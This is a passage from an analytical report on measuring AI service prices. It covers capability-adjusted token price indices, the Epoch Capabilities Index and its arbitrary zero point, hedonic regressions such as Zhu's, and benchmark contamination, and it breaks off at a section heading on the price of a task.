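Gundlach and colleagues worry that this will concentrate access to the best models among people and organisations with large budgets. It could also slow development, they add, because reinforcement learning requires developers to run their models on many tasks too. Some evaluations are already expensive; running one version of OpenAI's o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI cost about $3,000 per task. There is a separate debate about how costs have changed for agents, which work through many steps.

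### How much progress came with higher spending

To see how much of the improvement in scores went with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues turned the regression around and ran it twice, the second time holding cost fixed:

logit(score) = α + β × t + error

logit(score) = α + β* × t + γ × log(benchmark cost) + error

If β* is much smaller than β, much of the apparent progress coincided with more expensive runs. For models on the GPQA Diamond Pareto frontier, β is 1.30 and β* is 0.68, which is 48% lower. A year of progress raises a score of 50% to about 79% at a rate of β and 66% at a rate of β*.

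The drop was smaller on the other two tests, from 2.6 to 2.2 on Mock AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly making the models more expensive to run. The best scores available within a fixed budget show a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, progress at low budgets levelled off. On Mock AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match the score of a $1 model from about three months earlier.

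"About half" is a reasonable summary for GPQA Diamond, but the share depends on which models are in the sample. Among the seven record-setting models, the time coefficient is 1.00 with or without the control for cost. Seven models are too few to separate rising costs from the passage of time, so this doesn't show that spending was irrelevant. Comparing their rate of 1.00 with the cost-adjusted 0.68 would put the share at about a third.

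Neither figure proves that the extra spending caused the progress. Expensive models tend to differ in other ways, such as size and training data, and the regression attributes some of the effects of those differences to cost.

### Three ageing benchmarks

All these estimates come from science questions, competition mathematics and bugs in Python software. They use the lowest list price, which may come from a slow host and leaves out any discount a large customer negotiates. Cached input makes up much of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, and Gundlach and colleagues used current prices for it because past ones weren't available. Epoch AI warns that part of the fast decline in costs may be an artefact of testing, because distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

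The tests have quickly become too easy for the top models. The best GPQA Diamond score on Vals AI's leaderboard is 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. It has also archived the real AIME, on which it reports that the top models are now nearly perfect. High scores are a particular problem for a regression that uses the logit, because near the top of the scale one more correct answer moves the logit about six times as far as it does at 50%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so luck on a few of them can then noticeably change the estimated price of quality.

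SWE-bench Verified has bigger problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, because the old one is increasingly contaminated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also upgraded its testing software in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, so its later results can't simply extend the series that Gundlach and colleagues used. SWE-bench Pro may not stay useful for long either, since OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

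Extending the price series beyond 2025 would therefore mean running the older models on new tests, which gets harder as hosts stop offering them.

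## Dividing token prices by a capability score: a proposal for the national accounts

Benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, but a price index has to run for much longer. A capability scale can avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The best-known one is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In April 2026, four economists used it to propose an AI price index for the national accounts. They divided each model's token price by its ECI score, so their result depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point.

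### One scale for models that took different tests

The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all three together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power.

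Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy test. Model Y scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and Model Z scores 88% on the hard one. Moving from 50% to 88% takes two units of capability, so Y is two units above X, and Z is two units above Y and four above X, although X and Z have no test in common. The formula also predicts that X would score about 12% on the hard test. Each test is an anchor benchmark because both an older and a newer model have taken it.

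Real benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are about equally difficult, but a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the first version of the capability score to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They accept that one number can't describe a model fully. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The estimates are also uncertain, especially for older models. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

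### An arbitrary zero

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. The predicted scores therefore stay the same if we add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. The benchmark data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so someone has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and set that test's slope to 1. Epoch AI's current method first puts zero at the average difficulty of all the benchmarks, then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that differences between models are meaningful but absolute values by themselves are not.

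Capability scores work like temperatures in Celsius. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, so GPT-5 looks 66% more capable, but on the published ECI it looks only 19% more capable. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on where its scale puts zero.

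### The proposed index

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), argues that a company paying for access to a model is in effect renting capital. National accounts mostly record such payments as current expenses. In a competitive market, the rental price and the purchase price of capital fall together, so the price of AI services can stand in for the price of AI capital.

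Their data cover 21 releases between March 2023 and March 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each price is the plain average of the input and output list prices at launch, which gives $45 per million tokens for GPT-4. The adjusted index is:

index = 100 × (price ÷ ECI score) ÷ (GPT-4's price ÷ GPT-4's ECI score)

They then fit a trend line to the logarithm of the index, giving the releases different weights:

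| Group | Releases | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream leading models | 13 | 1 |
| Models launched at a premium: o3, two versions of o1, and three of Claude Opus | 6 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 ($1.37) and GPT-5.2 Pro ($94.50) | 2 | Excluded |

Bontadini and colleagues give the premium models less weight because they expect competition to bring such launch prices down. They treat DeepSeek-R1 as a one-off shock from a new competitor and GPT-5.2 Pro as a specialist product.

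| | Fall per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Token price | 24.5% | From a 46.1% fall to a 5.7% rise |
| Token price divided by ECI score | 38.5% | From a 56.2% fall to a 13.7% fall |

The unadjusted prices may not have fallen at all. The trend line explains only 15% of their variation and starts at $21 in March 2023, less than half of GPT-4's price.

Some of the grouping is debatable. Claude Opus had the same $45 average price at three launches over 17 months, which looks more like a permanent premium tier than a brief launch price. GPT-5.4 Pro, at $21, counts as mainstream although it succeeds the excluded GPT-5.2 Pro. A recalculation from the draft's table gives a token price decline of 26% a year for the mainstream models alone, 21% with all 19 included models weighted equally, and 9% with the two excluded outliers added at the same weight. Excluding the outliers therefore changes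 the result more than giving premium models less weight.

### Testing the formula

Bontadini and colleagues report that the token price fell from $45 to $21, or to about $8 after the capability adjustment. The scores they describe don't support the $8 figure. They rely on Epoch AI's estimate that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Counting backwards and forwards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 gives about 119 for GPT-4 and 156 for March 2026:

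$21 × 119 ÷ 156 = $16

With Epoch AI's published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 126.2 and 158.6, the result is $16.70.

The result also changes if we move the scale's zero point, which the ECI allows. In each row of the table below, we subtract the same number of points from both scores, so the gap between the models stays at 37 points.

| Points subtracted | GPT-4 | March 2026 | Adjusted price |
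|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 156 | $16.02 |
| 87 | 32 | 69 | $9.74 |
| 100 | 19 | 56 | $7.13 |
| 110 | 9 | 46 | $4.11 |
| 118 | 1 | 38 | $0.55 |

All five rows fit the benchmark data equally well. The second is close to the scale that Ho and colleagues used, since WinoGrande's difficulty works out to about 87 ECI points. If zero were set at the benchmarks' average difficulty, any model scoring below it would have a negative price. Changing the unit doesn't matter, because doubling both scores leaves their ratio the same.

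The last row of the release table in the draft's appendix, for GPT-5.4 Pro, gives yet another figure, an adjusted index of 25.1, which is $11.30. The row before it, for Claude Opus 4.6, comes to $8.40, which may be the source of the reported $8. The trend line ends at $4.90.

The appendix doesn't list the ECI scores, but dividing the unadjusted index by the adjusted one gives each model's score relative to GPT-4's. If GPT-5 is at 150, where the scale fixes it, GPT-4 must be at about 85. That is about 40 points below Epoch AI's score for GPT-4 and lower than the 96 Epoch AI gives LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released a few weeks before GPT-4. The same calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 116, but the scale fixes it at 130.

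The low score for GPT-4 makes the improvement since then look larger and the measured price decline faster. Rerunning the regression on the appendix data reproduces both reported rates. Replacing the implied scores with Epoch AI's published ones slows the adjusted decline from 38.5% a year to about 30%. Subtracting 100 from every published score raises it to about 45%.

### Why a regression doesn't need a zero

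Bontadini and colleagues decided against hedonic regression. They argue that it needs a stable list of measurable characteristics and works best when products improve gradually. AI often improves in jumps, through new model designs or much larger training runs. Its gains also come from chips, software and data working together, so an index based on any one of these would miss part of the improvement. They therefore prefer to measure the performance of the finished model.

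This is a good argument against regressing prices on technical specifications. Intel's chips showed how a specification such as clock speed can stop being a good guide to performance. But a regression can also use the capability score itself as its quality variable. If the score is good enough to divide by, it is good enough to put in a regression, where the choice of zero has no effect:

ln(price) = a + b × (C − 100) + time trend = (a − 100b) + b × C + time trend

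Subtracting 100 from every score changes only the constant and leaves the coefficient b and the time trend the same. The spacing between scores can still distort the result, as it can in Zhu's hedonic index.

Applying this regression to the same 19 releases, with the same weights and Epoch AI's published scores, gives a price decline of about 79% a year, twice the rate that Bontadini and colleagues report. The results differ because the two methods put different values on an ECI point. In the regression, which estimates that value from market prices, an extra point goes with a price about 12% higher. Dividing by the score values a point at only about 0.7%, because one point is 0.7% of a typical score of 140, and that percentage comes entirely from the choice of zero for the scale.

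The 79% estimate is rough. Newer models in this sample are nearly always more capable (the correlation between date and score is 0.95), so the effects of date and capability are hard to separate, and the 95% interval runs from 48% to 92%. The appendix also dates o3 and GPT-5 more than five months too late, and correcting this lowers the estimate to about 75%. A better sample would include many cheap, less capable models from each period.

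### What a statistical agency would need

Bontadini and colleagues suggest that an index like theirs could go into a satellite account, a set of supplementary tables published alongside the main national accounts. They estimate that AI made up 17% of the $1.24 trillion global software market in 2025, and they propose a separate method for each part of that market:

- For older software, agencies would keep the existing price indices.
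- For AI features added to older products, they would compare the price of the same product with and without the features.
- For AI services such as model access, they would use the capability-adjusted index.
- For agents built into business software, they would price a completed task and adjust for the share of tasks that the agent can finish.

Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that the second method's index misses any improvement in an AI feature whose surcharge stays the same. They also note that the ECI belongs to a private organisation, so agencies would have to agree on who controls the method and how often to update it.

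Revisions would be another difficulty. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, which can shift a model's score even if its own results haven't changed. In an earlier fit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 152.0. In a later one, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, with 153.3 against 153.1. If each point is worth 12%, revisions of this size would noticeably change the index. An agency would need to keep a dated copy of the scores behind each published figure.

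### Official software prices in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a matched-model index for consumer software and makes no explicit adjustment for quality, as Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a note published by the Federal Reserve Board. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reuses that index in its own measure of consumer prices, the PCE index.

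As with Intel's chips, this worked reasonably well while sellers discounted old versions. But a subscription that improves every month has no old version to discount. AI features also cost the provider money each time somebody uses them. If people use them more and the provider raises the subscription price to cover the cost, the index records the whole increase as inflation, even though customers are getting more.

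Prices in the software category had fallen by about 5% a year for decades, but between November 2025 and March 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 73%. Part of the reason was that the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes flash drives, whose prices had soared, in its index for the category, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis applies that index to spending that does not include them.

To estimate the effect of better AI, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many benchmarks. Across 117 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 39.4% in about four months. They then assumed that either a quarter or half of this gain carried over to consumer software. A quarter is 9.85% over four months, or 32.6% a year, which reduces the rise in software prices, excluding flash drives and other blank media, from 74.3% to 31.5%:

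1.743 ÷ 1.326 = 1.315

The table shows the effect on the whole category and on core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy. All figures are annual rates.

| | Software category | Core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 73.1% | 4.38% |
| Without the flash-drive mismatch | 52.0% | 4.22% |
| Also counting a quarter of the AI gain | 22.0% | 3.96% |
| Also counting half of the AI gain | 1.1% | 3.73% |

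Barbarino and colleagues present these as illustrations and say that the full benchmark gain is probably an upper limit for consumer software. The gain also depends heavily on the measure. A rise from 10% to 20% on a hard test counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 80% to 90% on an easier one counts as 12.5%. On the ECI, the same three upgrades raised scores by only 4.6%, 3.3% and 1.0%, so an agency that divided token prices by ECI scores would have made almost no adjustment.

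Advisor Perspectives' *Small Improvements To Big Numbers* (2026) reported in July that the Bureau of Economic Analysis would introduce new price measures for software, legal services and portfolio management in the data due on 30 September, with revisions going back five years. Forecasters expected the changes to lower core PCE inflation by about 0.2 percentage points.

### The Bank of Canada paper on AI production

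In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) found a much faster price decline. They sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They combined the price changes in a chained Fisher index, adding each new tier a month after it first appeared. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, or 97%. Because the typical response also became 2.2 times longer each year, they adjusted the decline to 16-fold a year, or 94%.

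The tiers avoid the problem with zero because sorting models into them requires only the order of their scores. They also capture the effect of cheap new models, which Bontadini and colleagues mostly leave out because they follow each developer's leading releases. This difference in coverage probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 38.5%.

Korinek and McKelvey used their price index to estimate how fast AI output is growing in the United States. Spending on AI computing grew about 2.44-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Dividing that growth by the change in price gives the growth in real output. The table shows the result for each of the rates above, assuming all the spending went on running models.

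| Price measure | Fall per year | Growth in real output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token price, Bontadini and colleagues | 24.5% | 3.2-fold |
| The same, divided by ECI score | 38.5% | 4.0-fold |
| Regression on the same releases | 79% | 12-fold |
| Cheapest model in each tier, Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |

The choice of price index changes the growth of real output by more than a factor of ten. Korinek and McKelvey's final estimate is that AI production grows more than 20-fold a year. This is lower than 39-fold because they assume that about half of computing goes to research and training, where they use a smaller efficiency gain of threefold a year.

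Their method combines an estimate of computing costs with an index of what customers pay, so it works only if providers' profit margins stay roughly constant. They also caution that better benchmark results may not bring an equal gain in economic value, a doubt Denison had about the computer index.

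## A hedonic index for AI services: Zhu's study of 2025 and 2026 prices

The 19 releases in Bontadini and colleagues' draft were too few for a precise regression. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu runs the same kind of regression on thousands of list prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell 40% a year (a log rate of 0.51), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (log rates of 0.11 to 0.89). A matched-model index of the same market fell only 7% a year (a log rate of 0.07).

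These results come from the November 2026 version. In the first version, from September, Zhu reported a decline of 0.73, but later withdrew that figure because of a problem with the last month of prices.

### The prices and the scores

The study starts from 21,024 list prices for text and code models sold through APIs. Most come from Artificial Analysis, whose old pages Zhu recovered from the Internet Archive. Zhu also checked prices against providers' own pricing pages, but could recover a price from the archive for only 177 of the 517 combinations of provider and month. Zhu recorded the reason for each gap and didn't fill any in. Forty prices checked by hand all matched their sources, but they came from current web pages, so this check didn't test the archived prices.

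Each model gets one price, an average that weights the input token price three times as heavily as the output token price. A model sold at several levels of reasoning effort has one price per token but several capability scores. Zhu splits the model's weight among those scores so that a model with five levels doesn't count five times.

Only models with a capability score can enter the regression. In the September version, that left 6,158 observations, or about 200 a month, covering 500 models over 31 months.

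Capability comes from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The model is a close relative of the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

As before, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. Zhu fixes the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so a score of 50% on that test corresponds to a θ of 0.

Zhu's statistical model assumes that the error has the same typical size on every benchmark. Zhu tried letting the size vary, but the calculation failed because a benchmark with only a handful of scores could be fitted almost perfectly, which shrank its error towards zero. Benchmarks that have become too easy provide little information about the best AI models, and a single error size can't account for this.

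### Ten benchmarks that join the old models to the new

Few benchmarks cover both the models of 2023 and those of 2026, so the scale depends on the ones that do. Zhu set the rule for choosing these anchor benchmarks before looking at which would qualify. An anchor needs at least ten scored models on each side of 1 July 2024, and the newer models' scores must still vary, with a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten benchmarks qualified. The last column shows which of them later looked suspect in a contamination check.

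| Anchor | What it tests | Models before July 2024 | Models after | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 38 | 217 | Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 21 | 209 | No |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems | 10 | 150 | No |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 102 | 33 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 34 | 74 | No |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 69 | 11 | Yes |
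| ARC | School science | 66 | 10 | Yes |
| METR Time Horizons | Length of task a model can finish | 11 | 38 | Too few models to check |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 69 | 16 | Yes |

Several of these links are weak. HellaSwag and ARC each connect the two eras through only ten newer models, and developers themselves supplied most of the scores on the older tests.

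Zhu estimates the scale in two stages. The first uses only the ten anchors and the 480 models that took at least one of them. The second holds the anchors' slopes and difficulties fixed and places every other benchmark and model relative to them. This keeps a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but a defect in an anchor affects all the other estimates.

### Thirteen months at a time

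Zhu uses the time-dummy regression from the start of the report, fitting it to 13 months of prices and keeping only the change in the monthly constant δ between the last two months. Zhu then moves the window forward by a month and repeats this. The window from February 2024 to February 2025 gives the change from January to February 2025, and the next gives the change from February to March. Splicing 18 of these changes together gives the index up to July 2026.

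The rolling window lets b change over time. In the September version, b fell from 0.79 in the earliest window to 0.45 in the latest, which means that one standard deviation of extra capability went with a price 2.2 times as high at the start but only 1.6 times as high by the end.

The September rates depend substantially on the choice of window, running from 0.41 to 0.76 across windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, with or without a separate price level for each provider. Each window length starts the series at a different date, so part of that spread comes from covering different periods.

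Errors in the month constants from the same regression are highly correlated (0.96 on average), so most of the shared error cancels when we subtract one constant from the next. Zhu's first attempt treated the constants as independent, which made the typical standard error more than seven times too large. As a result, some of the intervals around the index included negative prices.

### A fall made entirely of quality

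The identity from the start of the report splits the result into a price term and a quality term:

−0.51 = +0.07 − 0.58

The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the quality term accounts for slightly more than all of the measured decline in quality-adjusted price. With b at its median of 0.56, a quality term of 0.58 means the average model on sale gained about one standard deviation of capability a year.

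Average prices rose 7% a year while the matched-model index fell 7%. The matched index follows only models that were already on sale, and some of those got cheaper. The average also reflects models being introduced and withdrawn, so it can rise without any price increases if new models cost more than the average or withdrawn models cost less.

The matched index fell about a seventh as much as the quality-adjusted index. As with Intel's processors after 2010, sellers mostly kept the prices of existing models unchanged and offered better value through new ones. Zhu also calculated a plain average of price changes for models on sale in neighbouring months, without the chaining that statistical agencies use. In the September version, this average fell at almost exactly the same rate as the matched index.

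The gap between the matched and hedonic indices is large for national accounts. Zhu cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the six months to mid-2025, a factor of 2.4. Deflating this spending at the average rates above gives 2.5-fold growth in real output with the matched index and 3.1-fold growth with the hedonic index.

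### Why a few months carry the decline

When no model enters or leaves and no price changes, both terms in the identity are zero and the index stays the same. The prices of existing models hardly change, so the index falls mainly in months when better-value models arrive and is nearly flat in between.

How far it falls depends on how many arrive. Suppose 200 models are on sale and 20 more enter, each costing 70% less than the regression predicts for its capability. If b stays the same, the log change is:

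20 ÷ 220 × ln(0.3) = −0.11

That is a fall of about 10% in one month. If only one such model enters, the index falls by 0.6%. Zhu's index tracks the typical offer, whereas Epoch AI tracks the best one available, so a single cheap model can set a new record. This difference largely explains how the same market can yield both Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall and a fall of 40%.

In the September version, the first link lowered the index from 100 to 86.5 in February 2025. That is a log fall of 0.145, almost a fifth of the revised index's log fall over 18 months. Its standard error was 0.134, so even this large step isn't clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a decline comes from the months combined.

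The revised index is flat from the start of 2026. An annual rate of decline of 0.51 over 18 months gives a total fall of about 0.77. If nearly all of that fall came in 2025, prices fell by more than half that year and then stopped falling, so the average of 40% a year describes neither year well.

A flat index means that any rise in the average price was about as large as the market value of the added capability, so models may have kept improving. The fall in b also contributes to the flatness, because the same improvement lowers the index less when buyers pay a smaller premium for capability. An extra standard deviation of capability at an unchanged price would lower the index by 55% at the earliest b of 0.79, but by 36% at a b of 0.45.

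### The month that came from somewhere else

The September version ended in August 2026, one month later than the revised November version. Its annual rate of 0.73 gives a total log fall of 1.15 over 19 months, compared with a total of 0.77 over 18 months in the November version. If nothing else changed between the versions, August alone contributed a log fall of about 0.39, or 32%.

Zhu withdrew the results that relied on August prices because those prices came from a different source than the earlier months' prices. A hedonic index is very sensitive to a change of source because the regression treats differences in which models the sources list as changes in the market. For example, a model that had been on sale for a year looks new if only the new source lists it, and a model that the new source omits looks discontinued.

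Other September results seem to have had the same problem. The index with a 25-month window fell by 0.38 in logs from January to August 2026, and a separate index of the price per task fell by the same amount from March to August. Both falls are nearly equal to the August step, so there may have been little or no decline before it.

When statisticians change price sources, they normally collect prices from both for at least one month and measure the change within each source. One month of overlap would probably have shown immediately that the 32% drop was an artefact.

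### Errors in the capability scores

In the September data, θ was estimated more precisely for the most capable fifth of models, with a typical standard error of 0.084, than for the least capable fifth, with 0.187. This is because developers and leaderboards run far more tests on leading models than on old or obscure ones. Zhu had expected the newest models to have the least precise estimates, since many benchmarks have become too easy for them.

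Random error in a regressor doesn't just make the result less precise. It pulls the slope towards zero. If true capability has variance V and the errors have variance U, the regression recovers only a fraction of the true b:

estimated b = true b × V ÷ (V + U)

A smaller b means a smaller quality term, and so a slower measured fall in prices. Capability scales are usually rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that this reduces the bias in the slope, which is then multiplied by the square root of the fraction above instead of the fraction itself. This doesn't help a price index, because the rescaling also multiplies the measured gain in capability by the same square root. The quality term is the slope times the gain, so it is still multiplied by the full fraction.

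Zhu reports the index under three treatments of the problem:

- Draws. Instead of one score per model, the index uses 20 random values consistent with the model's benchmark results, runs the regression on each set and averages the answers. School-testing programmes developed this approach to show how uncertain each pupil's score was. It is the treatment Zhu chose in advance, and it gives the 0.51.
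- Point estimates. The regression uses the single best estimate for each model and ignores the error.
- Regression calibration. Each estimate is replaced with the true capability that one would expect given that estimate, which pulls poorly measured models towards the average.

Using random draws instead of point estimates can make the bias worse, because a point estimate already contains error and each draw adds more. In a survey of 3,059 Americans, Jerzak and Jessee related people's political knowledge to their sense of a duty to vote. The slope was 0.20 with draws, 0.42 with point estimates, and 0.67 when they estimated knowledge and its effect together.

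The draws use only the test results and omit the outcome, which in an AI index is the price. Kontopantelis, White and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome-sensitive multiple imputation*, treat it as settled that a model used to fill in missing values of an explanatory variable should include the outcome. Letting an AI model's price influence its capability score is statistically sound, but a statistical agency might find it hard to defend in public.

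Regression calibration avoids this by correcting the regressor directly. The review *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes how the analyst estimates the expected true value given the measured one, uses that estimate as the regressor, and widens the standard errors to allow for the extra step. According to *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (2025), the result is unbiased in a linear model if the measurement error is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known.

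The expected value should also take account of the other variables in the regression, in this case the month. Pulling every estimate towards one overall average by the same proportion would only change the unit of the scale, so the index would stay the same. Pulling each month's estimates towards that month's average corrects b and preserves the gain between months.

To illustrate the effect with very large errors, suppose the true b is 0.9, capability has a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.25. Average capability rises by one unit a year and average prices by 0.07. Each draw adds more error, also with a variance of 0.25.

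| Treatment | Estimated b | Log fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Point estimates | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Regression calibration by month | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Zhu's rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 across the three treatments, with and without the suspect anchors. The upper end matches that of the 95% interval only by coincidence. The interval accounts for chance in which prices were sampled, while this range comes from decisions about how to measure capability. Average prices are the same under every treatment, so nearly all of the range must come from the quality term, which varies from about 0.41 to 0.96.

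Averaging over draws widens the interval only slightly to allow for uncertain capability. In September this uncertainty made up about 5% of the variance of a typical monthly change. Capability still matters for the index, because a different treatment of the same scores moves the rate by more than 0.2.

The formula probably doesn't explain all of that movement, because random error would lower b by at most about 7%, even with draws, given standard errors of 0.08 to 0.19 on a scale whose standard deviation is 1 or more. The rest may come from how far apart each treatment places successive generations of models.

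### Six suspect anchors

Unlike random error, contamination doesn't average out. If newer models were trained on more of the old test questions, their scores are too high, so the measured gain in capability is too large and the index falls too fast. With b at 0.56, every 0.2 standard deviations of false improvement a year adds 0.11 to the index's annual log rate of decline.

Contamination can also slow the measured fall in prices if cheap models are more contaminated than expensive ones. The cheap models then look more capable than they are, so capability seems to add less to price than it does, which lowers b. In a threshold series, the same contamination speeds up the measured fall.

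Zhu tested the anchors with a method that examiners use to find questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. The capability formula gets an extra term:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d − γc) + error

Here c marks a model's group, such as later releases, and γ measures how much harder or easier the benchmark is for that group than its capability would predict. If γ is clearly different from zero, the benchmark is suspect. Zhu also allowed for scores bunching near 100%, which can produce a false alarm.

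Zhu planned to compare models released before each benchmark came out with those released after, since only the latter could have trained on it. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because MMLU, WinoGrande and the other old tests came out before nearly every model in the data, leaving no clean group for comparison. Zhu instead compared models by their year of release. This was possible for nine anchors, six of which were suspect: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

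A suspect result doesn't prove contamination. Models from different years differ in many ways, and the test flags a γ in either direction, so a suspect result may mean that newer models do worse on a benchmark than expected.

Zhu then re-estimated capability without the six. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scores. Yet under two of the three treatments, the annual rate of price decline fell by 0.40 to 0.51.

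Each of those two rates dropped by 0.40 or more, and the lowest rate under any combination is 0.34, so both must have started at 0.74 or higher. The headline 0.51 therefore can't be either of them. Point estimates and regression calibration both give a decline of 0.74 to 0.89 with all ten anchors, and 0.34 to 0.49 without the suspect ones. The draws probably make the headline rate too low, and any contamination of newer models probably makes it too high. The headline rate lies between the two groups of estimates, but that is no reason to think the errors cancel.

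### How the order can survive while the spacing changes

In this invented example, models P and Q sell for $1 and $2 in the first month. In the second month, R and S replace them at $2 and $4. The table gives the capability of all four models on two scales.

| Model | Month | Price | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | $2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | $2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| S | 2 | $4 | 3 | 2.2 |

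Both scales put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. On both, an extra unit of capability doubles the price within a month, which makes b equal to 0.69. The average log price rises by 0.69. On Scale 1 average capability rises by 2 units, and on Scale 2 by only 1.2:

Scale 1: 0.69 − 0.69 × 2 = −0.69, a fall of 50%

Scale 2: 0.69 − 0.69 × 1.2 = −0.14, a fall of 13%

Comparing Q with R shows why. Both cost $2. On Scale 1, R is one unit better than Q and would have cost $4 at the old rate, so its price has halved. On Scale 2, R is only slightly better and would have cost $2.30, so its price has fallen by about 13%. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would have changed only the unit of measurement. The result is distorted because Scale 2 shrinks the gap between the generations but not the gaps within them.

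Removing the six anchors can do this because they supply much of the scale's information about how far the older models are from the newer ones. The six account for about 90% of the anchor scores from before July 2024 and about 39% of the later ones. Without them, the distance between the generations depends on 76 older scores instead of 783.

Some of the change in the index could therefore come from thinner data, but another of Zhu's checks suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Requiring 20 models on each side of July 2024 also leaves only four anchors, yet in September it changed the rate by just 0.02. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because those four anchors include GPQA Diamond and MMLU and keep about a third of the older scores.

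The four anchors that survive the contamination check aren't obviously cleaner. The test Zhu originally planned could be applied only to WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR Time Horizons, and all three failed it in the September results. By Zhu's measure, MATH Level 5 has been too easy for the best models since May 2025, and OTIS Mock AIME since April 2026. The lower rates show how much the result depends on which old benchmarks one trusts, so they can't be read as the index with contamination removed.

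Rankings are a weak check for this purpose because almost any sensible measure will produce a similar order across hundreds of models, from early open-weight ones to the latest releases. Zhu's scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many of the same benchmarks, and 0.70 with people's preferences in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which doesn't use those benchmarks. Neither correlation shows whether the gap between two generations is one unit or 0.2.

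A single scale may also not be enough. Most pairs of anchors rank models similarly, but GSM8K agrees poorly with the older knowledge tests, as one would expect if reasoning and knowledge were partly separate skills. Too few models have taken the same tests to settle this. If buyers pay for reasoning and knowledge at different rates, a single b can't describe both rates.

### Weighting by use

Zhu's main index is unweighted. Zhu weights models by use only as a side check, but weighting could make a large difference. In the earlier example, one new model out of 201 was priced 70% below its predicted level and lowered the unweighted index by 0.6%. If that model received 10% of all spending, it would lower a weighted index by about 11%.

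In September Zhu argued that a weighted index would probably fall faster, because much of the recorded traffic comes from customers who care a lot about price. That seems likely where switching is easy. But a company that has built its software around an expensive model may stay with it for a year after something cheaper appears, and its spending would make a weighted index fall more slowly. Zhu also believes that true prices fell faster than posted ones, as they would have if discounts grew over the period.

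### The price of a task

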